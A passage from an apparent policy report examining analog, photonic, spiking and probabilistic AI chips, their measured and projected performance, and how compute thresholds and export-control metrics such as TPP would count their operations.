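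One of IBM's speech chips holds at most 17.8 million weights, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 56,000 of them. Denser memory could greatly reduce this number. Büchel and colleagues cite an estimate that cells stacked in three dimensions could run large models with up to a thousand times less energy than GPUs, but this is also a projection. Scaling up is more a problem of engineering and money than of principle, since a larger model mostly needs more arrays of the same kind. Noise may be the harder problem, because errors can build up from layer to layer, as they did in the speech model.

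### Why training is harder

Training needs two things that inference doesn't. One is the backward pass. A crossbar can in principle do this by applying voltages to the output wires and measuring currents on the input wires, but the noise then distorts the corrections as well as the predictions.

Training also requires a constant stream of small, precise changes to the weights. Suppose a pair of eight-level cells represents weights from −0.7 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A training step might call for a change of 0.0001, which the chip can't make. It would take 1,000 such changes in the same direction to add up to one level. The chip can keep a running total in digital memory and rewrite the cell when the total reaches a full level. But then it needs a precise digital number for every weight it trains, and moving those numbers uses some of the energy that the crossbar saved.

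Wear depends on the number of writes. Training the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example on its 2 × 10¹³ tokens, in batches of 10 million, would take two million updates. An inference chip might need programming only a few times in its life.

Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, reduce the problem by training far fewer numbers. They keep the original weights fixed and train two thin tables added beside each large one. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, two tables of 4,096 × 16 contain 0.8% as many numbers. The researchers also accumulate small changes before writing them, and reshape the inputs to reduce errors. These methods improved the fine-tuning of Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters under simulated noise, but they are not a way to train a model from scratch.

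Hopes for analog training were once higher. *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* repeats predictions that analog training could be 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than training on GPUs. Büchel and colleagues call the technology "rather unsuitable for training", although they have every reason to promote it, and they welcome the shift of computing power towards inference. They found that their adapted models gained at least as much as comparable digital models from generating many answers and choosing the best.

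This makes one loophole in the training thresholds less likely than it seemed from the arithmetic. Moving only the forward pass to analog chips could bring the trillion-parameter model below 10²⁶ digital operations, but the developer would have to rewrite the arrays two million times, because the weights change after every batch. Chips built for fixed weights are unsuitable for that. Gain cells could handle the rewriting, though they would need constant refreshing.

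These chips are much better suited to generating training data with a finished model, because its weights don't change. When a model learns from its own attempts at problems, the developer would have to copy each new version onto the chips, but could let it make many attempts before the next update.

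## Chips that compute with light

AI data centres already use light to carry data. A modulator turns the output of one digital chip into pulses of laser light, a fibre carries the pulses to another chip, and a detector turns them back into electrical bits. The GPUs at both ends still do all the arithmetic, so optical links do not change the number of operations in a training run or the TPP of a chip. They can shorten the run, because the GPUs spend less time waiting for data.

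In optical computing, light takes part in the multiplication itself, as currents do in an analog electronic chip. News reports about "photonic AI chips" can mean either optical computing or the use of light to connect chips, and some companies work on both. The American company Lightmatter published work on an optical processor in 2025, but its *A New Kind of Computer* presents the processor as a look ahead and says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips.

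### Multiplying with brightness

Take again the table with the rows (2, 0.5, 1) and (1, 3, −1) and the input (4, 2, 1). An optical element can easily dim a beam but not brighten it, so the operator first divides all the weights by 4 to bring them below 1. Leaving aside the light lost on the way, the first row works like this:

1. Modulators set three beams to a brightness of 4, 2 and 1 units.
2. The beams pass through elements that let through 50%, 12.5% and 25% of the light, which leaves 2, 0.25 and 0.25 units.
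3. A detector collects all three beams and produces a current that corresponds to 2.5 units.
4. A converter reads the current, and a digital circuit multiplies the result by 4 to get 10.

Brightness, like conductance, can't be negative, so the chip again measures the contribution from the weight of −1 separately and subtracts it. The second row gives 1 + 1.5 − 0.25 = 2.25, or 9 after scaling.

The dimming element is often a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits a beam into two arms, delays the light in one and recombines the two at a pair of outputs. Without a delay, the waves reinforce each other at one output and cancel at the other. A delay of half a wavelength reverses this. For delays in between, the first output receives a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light, where φ is the delay expressed as an angle, so a delay of 120° lets through the 25% in step 2.

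Designers can also connect many interferometers in a mesh, where the beams interfere repeatedly. The whole mesh multiplies by the table, and no interferometer holds a weight on its own. A digital computer has to calculate all the settings beforehand, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 table, according to Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*. They consider meshes unsuitable for attention, where the numbers in the table change with every token.

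Several wavelengths can travel along one channel without disturbing each other. In some designs, each input has its own wavelength, and each of a set of tiny rings diverts an adjustable share of one wavelength to a detector. In others, each wavelength carries a separate list of inputs through the same array. With ten wavelengths, a 64 × 64 array performs 40,960 MACs per step instead of 4,096.

The main argument for optical computing is that its energy use grows more slowly than the amount of computation. A 64 × 64 array performs 4,096 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. Doubling each side doubles the inputs and outputs but quadruples the MACs, and sending light across the larger array takes little extra energy as long as not too much light is lost.

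### What remains electronic

Beams can share a channel because they normally don't affect one another, but this also makes it hard to build a non-linear step out of light. Most chips convert the beams to electrical signals for that step. Some researchers use lasers or detectors that respond non-linearly, but the National University of Singapore describes these as bulky, power-hungry or unable to adapt to different tasks.

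Light also has no natural way to store a value. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) concludes that permanent storage must stay electronic for now, so all data has to be converted between electronic and optical form. Phase-change materials can hold weights on an optical chip, but they wear out and are hard to set precisely. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for weights from electronic memory. As in analog electronic chips, the converters also use a lot of energy, and Amdahl's law limits the gain.

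### The two Nature papers of 2025

In April 2025, Lightmatter and its competitor Lightelligence each described a chip in *Nature*. Lightmatter's processor has four 128 × 128 arrays and performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which implies about 500 million cycles per second. It uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 at its 16-bit peak performs about 1.4 trillion per watt, so the optical chip is less efficient.

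The photonic processor ran standard networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one image test it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. Liu, Hua and colleagues work for Lightelligence, a rival of the processor's maker, so they had no reason to exaggerate its performance. The tests did not include training networks.

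The chip depends heavily on electronics. It contains 50 billion transistors and about a million optical components. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) points out that light distributes the inputs, but electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results. The chip's number format, in which each block of numbers shares one exponent, is what the company calls "adaptive block floating-point". A developer who trained a model on such chips could therefore hardly claim, for the purposes of the European threshold, that the chips performed no floating-point operations.

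Lightelligence's chip, PACE, has a 64 × 64 array and more than 16,000 optical components. In *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) report a clock rate of up to 1 GHz and a delay of only 3 nanoseconds per cycle. Its average precision is 7.61 bits. PACE takes only ones and zeros as inputs, as Dumé (2025) explains in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*. It otherwise closely resembles chip A in the export-control example.

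The researchers used PACE for Ising problems, in which many two-valued variables influence each other and the task is to find the best combination. The chip feeds each result back in as the next input until the values settle. Dumé reports that it was 500 times faster at this than the best GPU-based systems. It was faster because of its short delay, since each round has to wait for the previous one. Training a large model depends more on the number of operations per second than on a short delay, and at 1 GHz the array performs about 8.2 trillion, less than half a percent of an H100's 8-bit peak. Lightelligence has since released *PACE 2*, a card with a 128 × 128 array.

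### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft researchers avoided most of the conversions by keeping the signal analog throughout the computation. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine in which 16 tiny lamps represent 16 numbers by their brightness. Liquid-crystal pixels dim the light according to the weights, and detectors add it up. Analog circuits then apply a non-linear step and reset the lamps for the next round. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds. A converter reads the numbers only once they stop changing, after about nine rounds. The repetition also counteracts noise, because each round pulls the numbers back towards the same final state.

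The machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, reconstructed part of a medical test image and solved a problem in settling financial transactions. In the digit test with 256 weights, digital layers before and after the optical part held another 12,704 weights. The researchers trained everything on digital hardware, using a simulation of the machine.

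Counting this machine's operations is awkward. It has no clock, so an official would have to work out the number of rounds by dividing the machine's settling time by the duration of one round. Each weight is also used in about nine MACs per input instead of one, so the usual estimate of 2*N* operations for a forward pass would miss about eight ninths of the operations.

Kalinin and colleagues project that a machine with 25 modules and 100 million weights would run at 400,000 TOPS with an efficiency of 500 TOPS per watt, compared with 4.5 for the latest GPUs at the time. The machine they built performs 512 operations every 20 nanoseconds, or about 0.026 TOPS, so the projected machine would be about 16 million times faster.

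### Peak rates of Chinese chips

In 2025 a laboratory in Shanghai presented Meteor-1, a chip that uses more than 100 wavelengths of light at once. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs the laboratory, reports a theoretical peak of 2,560 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at a clock rate of 50 GHz. That is 51,200 operations per cycle, as many as a 16 × 16 grid would perform with 100 wavelengths. Future Timeline (2025) compares the peak with the 1,321 TOPS of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, but the Meteor-1 figure was calculated, not measured.

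Reaching that speed would require packing the wavelengths very tightly. The chip handles a band about 40 nanometres wide, which leaves roughly 50 GHz for each of 100 wavelengths. A signal that changes 50 billion times per second takes up about 50 GHz, so there would be no gaps between neighbouring signals.

The evidence is stronger for LightGen, a chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to generate and denoise images, change their style and create three-dimensional scenes. They report that its speed and energy efficiency, measured from input to output, were each more than 100 times those of leading electronic chips. The chip contains over two million optical neurons. Techdatorom's *Chinese researchers develop optical AI chip outperforming Nvidia A100* gives its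 throughput as 35,700 TOPS and its efficiency as 664 TOPS per watt, which implies that it uses about 54 watts.

This measurement covers the whole process, so the objection to Meteor-1's peak rate doesn't apply. But the comparison was with the A100, a GPU from 2020, and used image tasks that suit an all-optical design. The university's OPTICompt Lab itself says that electronic modules let an optical chip handle harder tasks but make it slower and less efficient. LightGen would probably lose much of its advantage on a language model that needed electronic memory and attention.

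| Machine | Optical array | Speed in TOPS | Basis of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | four of 128 × 128 | 65.5 | reported for the built processor |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 8.2 | array size times top clock rate |
| Microsoft | 16 × 16 | 0.026 | array size divided by time per round |
| Meteor-1 | over 100 wavelengths | 2,560 | theoretical peak |
| LightGen | over two million optical neurons | 35,700 | reported throughput on image tasks |
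| H100, for comparison | none | about 2,000 | 8-bit peak |

### Neurophos and its 470 petaFLOPS

The highest figure comes from Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas. According to TechSpot's *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x*, the company says its technology could reach 470 petaFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, about ten times the speed of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs for similar power. This speed, the same as chip B's in the export-control example, is a design target, not a measurement. Peddie reports in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power* that the company has raised $110 million, has not yet shipped a product, and plans its first systems for around 2028.

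Neurophos has made optical modulators that it says are 10,000 times smaller than standard ones, but it has withheld details of their design (XPU.pub, *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution*). Its projections have changed. TechRadar's *US startup set to test new CPU* reported a projected 234,000 TOPS, with clock rates above 100 GHz and a pilot in 2027. Neurophos now plans a 1,000 × 1,000 array running at 56 GHz. One such array would perform about 112 petaFLOPS, so the speed it now advertises would require about four arrays, or four streams of data through one.

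Memory may limit the chip more than its optics do. According to Peddie, the design can read 20 terabytes per second from memory, or 40 trillion 4-bit weights a second. If the chip used each weight for only one MAC, it would reach 0.08 petaFLOPS. To reach 470 petaFLOPS, it would have to use each weight almost 6,000 times per read. That is possible when the chip processes thousands of tokens together, as in training or when serving very many users, but not when it serves only a few.

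### Training with light

Developers normally train an optical network in simulation on digital hardware and then transfer the weights to the chip. Defects in the chip make it behave differently from the simulation, which is one reason to train on the chip itself.

Optics has an advantage for the backward pass. Sending light backwards through a mesh multiplies it by the same table with rows and columns swapped, which is the operation needed to carry the error back to the previous layer. The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists an experiment of this kind that reached 97.2% accuracy on handwritten digits.

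*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16 × 16 chip that performed all the main steps of backpropagation. The chip carried out the forward multiplication, multiplied the errors by the weight table with its rows and columns swapped, and measured the products needed to correct the weights. It represents each signed number as the difference between two wavelengths, so it can handle negative corrections. An electronic controller averaged the products and changed the weights. Using 200 examples, the network learned to tell with 94% accuracy whether two noisy inputs were different.

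The team also ran a small language model, BERT-mini, on the chip to sort news articles by topic, with electronics handling steps such as normalisation. The chip got 90.5% right and the digital version 93.0%. The stated peak of 51.2 trillion operations per second shows how uncertain the counts are. An array of 256 weights at 50 GHz performs 25.6 trillion. The stated figure is twice that, apparently because it includes both wavelengths, although together they carry only one number.

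Other methods replace the backward pass with random changes to the settings. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) uses one of them to finish training a simulated chip with 1,796 adjustable parameters, after ordinary training. Each step needed 16 forward passes.

The largest networks trained with the help of light used direct feedback alignment. This method multiplies the final error by a fixed random table and sends the result straight to every layer, instead of carrying it back one layer at a time. The network gradually adapts so that these random signals become useful. Nobody needs to know the numbers in the table, so Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, could do the multiplication by shining a laser through a material that scatters light at random and recording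 the result with a camera. At full size, the table has a million inputs and two million outputs, and the device performs 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts.

Wang and colleagues used this device and a GPU to train a language model with 1.07 billion parameters and a climate model with 1.3 billion. The language model learned from only 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue and could consider just 24 tokens at a time. Training it took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for backpropagation on the GPU. In a speed test with a very large 96-layer network, the optical method was slightly faster, taking 13.09 milliseconds per example compared with 13.39 for backpropagation. They expect the advantage to grow with size, because the random table could be a thousand times larger on each side than the one the language model needed.

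The hardware method of estimating compute would give a figure about 7,000 times too high here. At peak speed, the device would perform about 10²⁰ operations in 20 hours, whereas the formula 6 × *N* × *D* gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ for two passes through the text. At least two thirds of the training operations would still run on digital chips, because the GPU runs the forward pass and calculates the weight changes. The trillion-parameter model would therefore still be well above the European threshold.

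### Size, loss and calibration

Optical components are large because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light. Each of Lightmatter's arrays takes up 349 square millimetres and holds 16,384 weights. A trillion-parameter model would fill 61 million of these arrays, so the chip has to keep loading new weights. Zhu and colleagues reply that the number of components is the wrong measure, since an optical chip can use many wavelengths and much higher clock rates. Kalinin and colleagues avoid a chip's limited area by sending light through open space, where one panel of pixels could hold up to 4 million weights.

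Light also gets weaker on its way through the chip. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume a loss of 0.23 decibels, or about 5%, at each interferometer. The longest path through a 100 × 100 mesh has 101 interferometers, which leaves 0.5% of the light, not counting the division of light among the outputs. For a 200 × 200 mesh, the figure is 0.002%. Stronger lasers can make up for this, but they use more power, and each extra bit of precision doubles the laser power needed.

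Ring designs lose less light but run out of wavelengths. At 10 billion inputs per second, each ring needs a band of about 100 GHz to work accurately, and the usual telecommunications band of 4,000 GHz has room for only 40. Slower inputs allow a larger array.

Heat changes how light travels through a chip, so the operator has to keep correcting for it. Lightmatter needed dedicated circuits to control and stabilise each of its roughly one million optical elements. *SKYLIGHT* (2026) reports that when tiny heaters set the weights, the heaters also warm their neighbours, which limits how closely designers can pack them.

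Low precision is becoming less of a problem for inference, since many models now run with 4-bit numbers. Lightmatter also amplifies the analog signal before converting it to digital, which preserves small differences without a more precise converter. However, training usually needs 16 bits, which optical chips have reached only by combining analog and digital steps.

Estimates of the energy efficiency of complete systems vary widely. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the upper limits at about 15 TOPS per watt for ring designs, 10 for meshes and 0.4 for simple grids of dimming elements, with 8-bit inputs and roughly 4-bit weights. IBM's electronic Hermes chip already reaches 9.76. Some of these researchers work at IBM, but they assumed ideal optical connections, which favours the optical designs. Zhu and colleagues simulated a design that can handle attention because it uses fast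 modulators for both the inputs and the weights. It was more efficient than Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre GPU, even with converters and memory included. *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (2026) reports that in system models the energy advantage grows with the size of the neural network. No one has yet built an optical machine large enough to test that prediction on a frontier model.

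## Spiking and probabilistic chips

Spiking and probabilistic chips depart further from a GPU's arithmetic than analog and optical chips do, so it is harder to say what officials should count when measuring these chips' compute. But several of the best-known spiking or brain-inspired chips are ordinary digital hardware.

### A neuron that waits for pulses

A spiking neuron adds the weights of incoming pulses to a running total and sends out a pulse of its own when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three inputs have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3:

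1. A pulse arrives on the first input, and the total rises from 0 to 0.6.
2. No pulse arrives. The total stays at 0.6 and the neuron does no work.
3. Pulses arrive on the second and third inputs. The total becomes 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8.
4. Another pulse arrives on the first input, and the total reaches 1.4. The neuron fires and subtracts the threshold, which leaves 0.4.

The neuron added a weight four times and subtracted the threshold once. A conventional chip that processed all three inputs at every step would have performed 12 MACs, or 24 operations.

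In many designs the total also leaks between pulses, as it does in nerve cells. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) drops the leak because it makes large models harder to train.

### Synaptic operations and FLOP

Engineers often rate spiking chips in synaptic operations per second. One synaptic operation is the delivery of one pulse across one connection, which usually requires one addition. The number of pulses depends on the data and on how the designer encodes numbers as pulses. In the simplest code, the number 5 becomes five pulses. In a bitwise code, each position in time stands for a binary digit, so 5 (101 in binary) becomes only two pulses.

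| Number to multiply by a weight | Additions with one pulse per unit | Additions with bitwise code | Operations on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 128 | 128 | 1 | 2 |

No fixed rate can convert synaptic operations into FLOP, since the same multiplication may take no additions or 128. The spiking version doesn't always do fewer operations. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which about 64% of the positions in the pulse trains are empty. If each number took up seven positions, as 8-bit numbers do in a signed bitwise code, the chip would perform about 2.5 additions for every MAC it replaced. It could still save energy, because an addition uses much less energy than a multiplication.

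Total processing performance (TPP), the score used in export controls, counts multiply-accumulate operations. On a literal reading, a purely spiking circuit has a TPP of zero because it only adds. Officials could answer that adding a weight amounts to multiplying it by 1 and adding the result. They would then have to score the chip at its theoretical maximum speed, as the 2022 rule did, even though it may never come near that speed in use.

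### Neuromorphic chips that are digital

This difficulty matters less than it seems for the chips people usually mention. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores that run small programs and store weights as 8-bit numbers. It uses fixed-point arithmetic, which is integer arithmetic with an agreed place for the binary point. SpiNNaker2, a machine for simulating brains, is even closer to a conventional computer. Each of its chips has about 150 ordinary ARM processor cores, with added circuits for multiply-accumulates.

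IBM's NorthPole chip doesn't use spikes. It resembles the brain mainly in keeping all the weights on the chip, next to the circuits that calculate. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 256 cores that handles 8-, 4- and 2-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers.

All three chips have digital processing units, so the wording of export entry 3A090 applies to them. The literature is inconsistent about whether such chips are digital. The survey *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) calls NorthPole an analog chip with 35 million phase-change memory cells, but that describes IBM's speech-recognition chip. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) treats NorthPole as event-driven and the original SpiNNaker as partly analog, whereas *Contemporary implementations of spiking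 bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes SpiNNaker as a massively parallel supercomputer with many cores.

A rack of 288 NorthPole chips performs 60,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 208 trillion per chip, which gives each chip a TPP of roughly 1,670. Each chip measures 800 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.1. Entry 3A090 covers chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 only if their density is at least 3.2. NorthPole falls outside the entry because it is large and fairly slow, and a conventional chip with the same figures would also be excluded.

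Kashif and colleagues use NorthPole as their main evidence that FLOP thresholds cannot capture neuromorphic hardware. They are right that its 4-bit integer operations aren't floating-point operations, but California's threshold counts integer operations too. The usual estimate of about two operations per parameter per token also works for NorthPole, so a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token, as it would on any digital chip that runs the whole network.

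### Language models on NorthPole and Loihi 2

DeBole and colleagues report that 16 NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model at 28,356 tokens per second. Each of 28 users received a new token in just under a millisecond. The cards drew 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token.

Kashif and colleagues compare this with an H100 and find NorthPole about 73 times as energy-efficient. But they take the H100's figures from a test with a single user, which leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. If the H100 had served 28 users without slowing down for any of them, NorthPole would have been only about 2.6 times as efficient. The H100 also used 16-bit intermediate results, compared with 4-bit ones on NorthPole.

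The servers around the cards use a lot of power too. A full rack draws 30 kilowatts, although its 288 cards would draw only about 16 at their typical limit of 55 watts each. It can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, with 2.8 milliseconds between tokens. IBM has also worked out how to spread a 120-billion-parameter model over 440 cards, but has not reported running the model that way. At the same number of parameters per card, a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700 cards, or 13 racks. NorthPole is an inference chip, so developers have to train their models on other hardware.

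The work on Loihi 2 is at an earlier stage. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model with 370 million parameters in which nearly every weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scaling factor. The chip can therefore replace matrix multiplication with additions and subtractions, and skip the 35% of those weights that are zero. It still multiplies some pairs of numbers elsewhere in the network. The team implemented one block of the model on one chip and estimated the performance of the whole model.

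| Hardware | Parameters | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 3 billion | 28,356 | 24 | measured, 28 users |
| Loihi 2 | 370 million | 41.5 | 405 | estimated, one user |
| Nvidia Jetson, a small GPU board | 400 million | 13 to 15 | 720 to 1,200 | measured, one user |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 370 million | about 13 | about 10,000 | measured, one user |

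The H100 again did poorly because it was underused. When it read a text of 16,000 tokens, which it could process in parallel, it needed only 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with an estimated 3.7 for Loihi 2. Loihi 2's advantage over the Jetson is more relevant, since both suit small devices, but it is only a factor of about two or three in energy. The gains are far larger on simpler tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, for which Kashif and colleagues cite a figure of several thousand times less energy than a GPU.

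The Loihi 2 model is also weak for its size. It averaged about 40% on six language tests, compared with 51% for a conventional model with 500 million parameters. Abreu and colleagues expect that better training would close much of this gap.

### Where SpikingBrain was trained

The largest spiking language models are the Chinese Academy of Sciences' SpikingBrain models, which have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an already trained conventional model, and continued its training on about 150 billion tokens. For the smaller model, the formula 6 × *N* × *D* gives about 6 × 10²¹ operations for this continued training, in addition to those used to train Qwen2.5-7B.

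SpikingBrain trains on GPUs without sending pulses through the network. The GPU divides each number by a threshold and rounds the result to an integer, which stands for the number of pulses a neuron would send. It then multiplies matrices in the ordinary way and ignores the rounding in the backward pass. A chip built for spikes would later expand the integers into pulses, but the model also runs on GPUs without that step. A regulator can therefore count the compute used to train SpikingBrain as it would for any other model, even if every user later runs it on spiking hardware.

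The most striking result is that the 7-billion-parameter model starts answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster. This speedup comes mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation, with little contribution from spiking. Other developers use this form of attention in models with no spikes.

SpikingBrain2.0 followed in April 2026. Its developers converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter language model and a second version that also handles images. The two conversions took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours in total on Nvidia A100s, which is at most about 4 × 10²¹ operations at 50% utilisation. In a simulation of a spiking chip, the pulses cut power by nearly half and chip area by 71% compared with an 8-bit digital design. A new generation of GPUs can offer savings as large as these.

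Training could be harder to measure if it happens on the spiking hardware itself. Kashif and colleagues point out that some neuromorphic chips adjust their weights while in use, so there may be no separate training run to measure. None of the language models above learns this way.

### Drawing samples from noise

A spiking chip still calculates a definite answer, whereas a probabilistic or thermodynamic chip draws random samples. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains that a sampling chip's inputs are the parameters of the distribution it samples from. Extropic is an American start-up whose chips use the electrical noise of ordinary transistors.

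These chips contain randomly switching elements called probabilistic bits, or p-bits, which take the value 1 or −1. Suppose the three neighbours of one p-bit have the values 1, 1 and −1, and their connections to it have strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their combined influence is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. The p-bit's average value is the hyperbolic tangent of 0.6, about 0.54, so it takes the value 1 about 77% of the time. With no influence from its neighbours, it would do so half the time.

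The chip uses Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of p-bits at a time. The p-bits in a group are not connected to each other, and each p-bit updates according to its neighbours' latest values. After enough rounds, the p-bits as a whole take on each pattern with the probability that the connections define.

Normal Computing, another American start-up, uses continuous voltages instead of bits. Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* compares its circuits to connected springs. Suppose two such circuits have stiffnesses and connections given by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Noise makes both voltages fluctuate. In suitable units, the average square of each voltage settles at 0.67 and the average product of the two at −0.33. These are the entries of the matrix's inverse, so the circuits have inverted the matrix without doing any multiplication.

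The user still has to measure the averages. For a 256 × 256 table, 10,000 readings would give an error of around 1%, but multiplying the voltages in pairs would take about 6.6 × 10⁸ MACs on a digital chip, while a standard digital inversion needs only about 3.4 × 10⁷ operations. The physical method looks better when the user wants the samples themselves, or only the average voltages, which can give the solution to a system of equations.

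### What companies have built by late 2026

*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes Normal's first machine, which had eight connected circuits on a printed board. The company finished designing a chip, CN101, in June 2025. ARIA, a British government research agency that funds the project, reports in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that the chip passed its first test in August 2025. However, the agency says it is unclear how far the approach can scale.

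According to Normal Computing's *Normal ASICs*, CN101 handles problems with 256 variables, and a successor planned for 2026 would handle over 1,000 and generate images. When the company announced CN101, it expected a chip for advanced video models by early 2028. It now plans video generation for 2029.

Extropic has shipped dozens of desktop systems with its small test chip, X0. The company's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduces Z1, a much larger chip whose design has gone to the factory. Z1 has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others. It updates them more than 50 million times a second and uses less than a watt. Customers are due to get early access in 2027.

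P-bits can be built from digital circuits instead of relying on physical noise. *Probabilistic Computers for MIMO Detection* (2026) describes a p-bit machine that separates radio signals and runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a digital chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. A dedicated-chip design would need 4 million logic gates for 1,408 p-bits. Export entry 3A090 would treat that chip as digital. Z1 is harder to classify because its p-bits have two values, as digital bits do, but physical noise determines which value they take.

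### Diffusion models and small transformers

Image generators are the most natural use for these chips. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes splitting each step between two chips. A GPU would run the neural network that estimates what the image should look like, and a probabilistic chip would make the random draw that produces the next version. In today's models the network accounts for nearly all the computation, so speeding up the draw alone would gain little. The paper therefore proposes making the draws more elaborate, so that they contribute more to the result.

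*Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) describes a system that uses no neural network. The connections between the system's noisy elements store what it has learned, and its natural motion turns noise into an image. So far this has worked only in a digital simulation.

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) extends this work to language with small models that resemble transformers but connect each output to only four inputs. Z1 would run these sparse layers, and an FPGA would handle most of the rest. For a four-layer model, Extropic estimates 0.29 microjoules per token, compared with 41 for an H100 running at 10% of its peak, a 139-fold gain in efficiency. If the H100 ran at its peak, the gain would be 14-fold.

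Both figures leave out the last step, in which the model scores every word in its vocabulary. If the FPGA did this step, its total would rise to about 136 microjoules. On Extropic's own assumptions about the H100, a GPU running at 10% of its peak would need about 132 microjoules for the complete model, so the FPGA's advantage would disappear. The last step makes up a smaller share of the work in larger models. A GPU could do this step instead, but in a model of this size it would then use most of the energy.

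### What a MAC count would say about Z1

Suppose every p-bit on Z1 takes a new value 50 million times a second. An official could describe its speed in at least three ways:

| Convention | Speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' values of 1 and −1 only add or subtract, so there are no MACs | 0 MACs per second | 0 |
| Each new random value is one operation | 13.5 trillion operations per second | no MACs to score |
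| Each new value takes 16 MACs with 4-bit weights | 216 trillion MACs per second | about 1,700 |

The last convention gives this one-watt chip about the same TPP as NorthPole. Z1 is less than 12 millimetres on each side, so if its transistors were non-planar, the type that counts, its performance density would be at least 12, twice the upper limit in 3A090. Under the first convention, no number of Z1 chips would reach a threshold.

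Even the highest figure is a poor measure of useful work. In the language model, Z1 represents each of four inputs with four p-bits and averages 32 samples for every output, so it performs 512 weighted additions to do the work of four MACs. The chip also has no fixed bit length, because its precision depends on the number of samples. Each additional bit requires four times as many samples, so a user who wants 6 bits instead of 4 has to wait for 16 times as many or use more chips.

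The training compute of these models is easier to count because Extropic trained them on digital hardware. Based on runs of up to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, Extropic estimates that they need about ten times as many training FLOP as GPT-2 to predict text equally well. If that ratio held for much larger models, a developer designing for Z1 would reach the European threshold with a weaker model than a competitor designing for GPUs.

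## Whether such chips could be made outside the controlled supply chain

Peking University's analog equation solver was made with a commercial 40-nanometre process, several generations older than any that needs ASML's EUV machines. If factories that old could make useful AI chips, there would be a gap in the controls on China. But a machine for large models needs more than the array that does the multiplication, and several of its other parts are as hard for China to get as the parts of a GPU.

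### The parts of a large machine

The optical parts are the easiest to make, because Chinese factories already produce them for the links between data-centre chips. In a Hong Kong stock exchange listing document, a Chinese laser maker describes itself as one of the few companies that can produce continuous-wave lasers, the steady light sources used in many optical processors, on a scale of ten million units. Another company's document at the exchange describes putting modulators, detectors and waveguides on one silicon chip with mature manufacturing processes, and its modules are already in mass production.

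All About Industries' *China Accelerates the Chip Race with New Advancements in Photonics* reports that Chinese manufacturers have about 42% of world capacity for thin-film lithium niobate, a material for fast modulators. They have only about 4% of the market for especially fast laser chips. This weakness matters less for computing than for communication, as long as designers keep the laser's output steady and use a modulator to switch the light.

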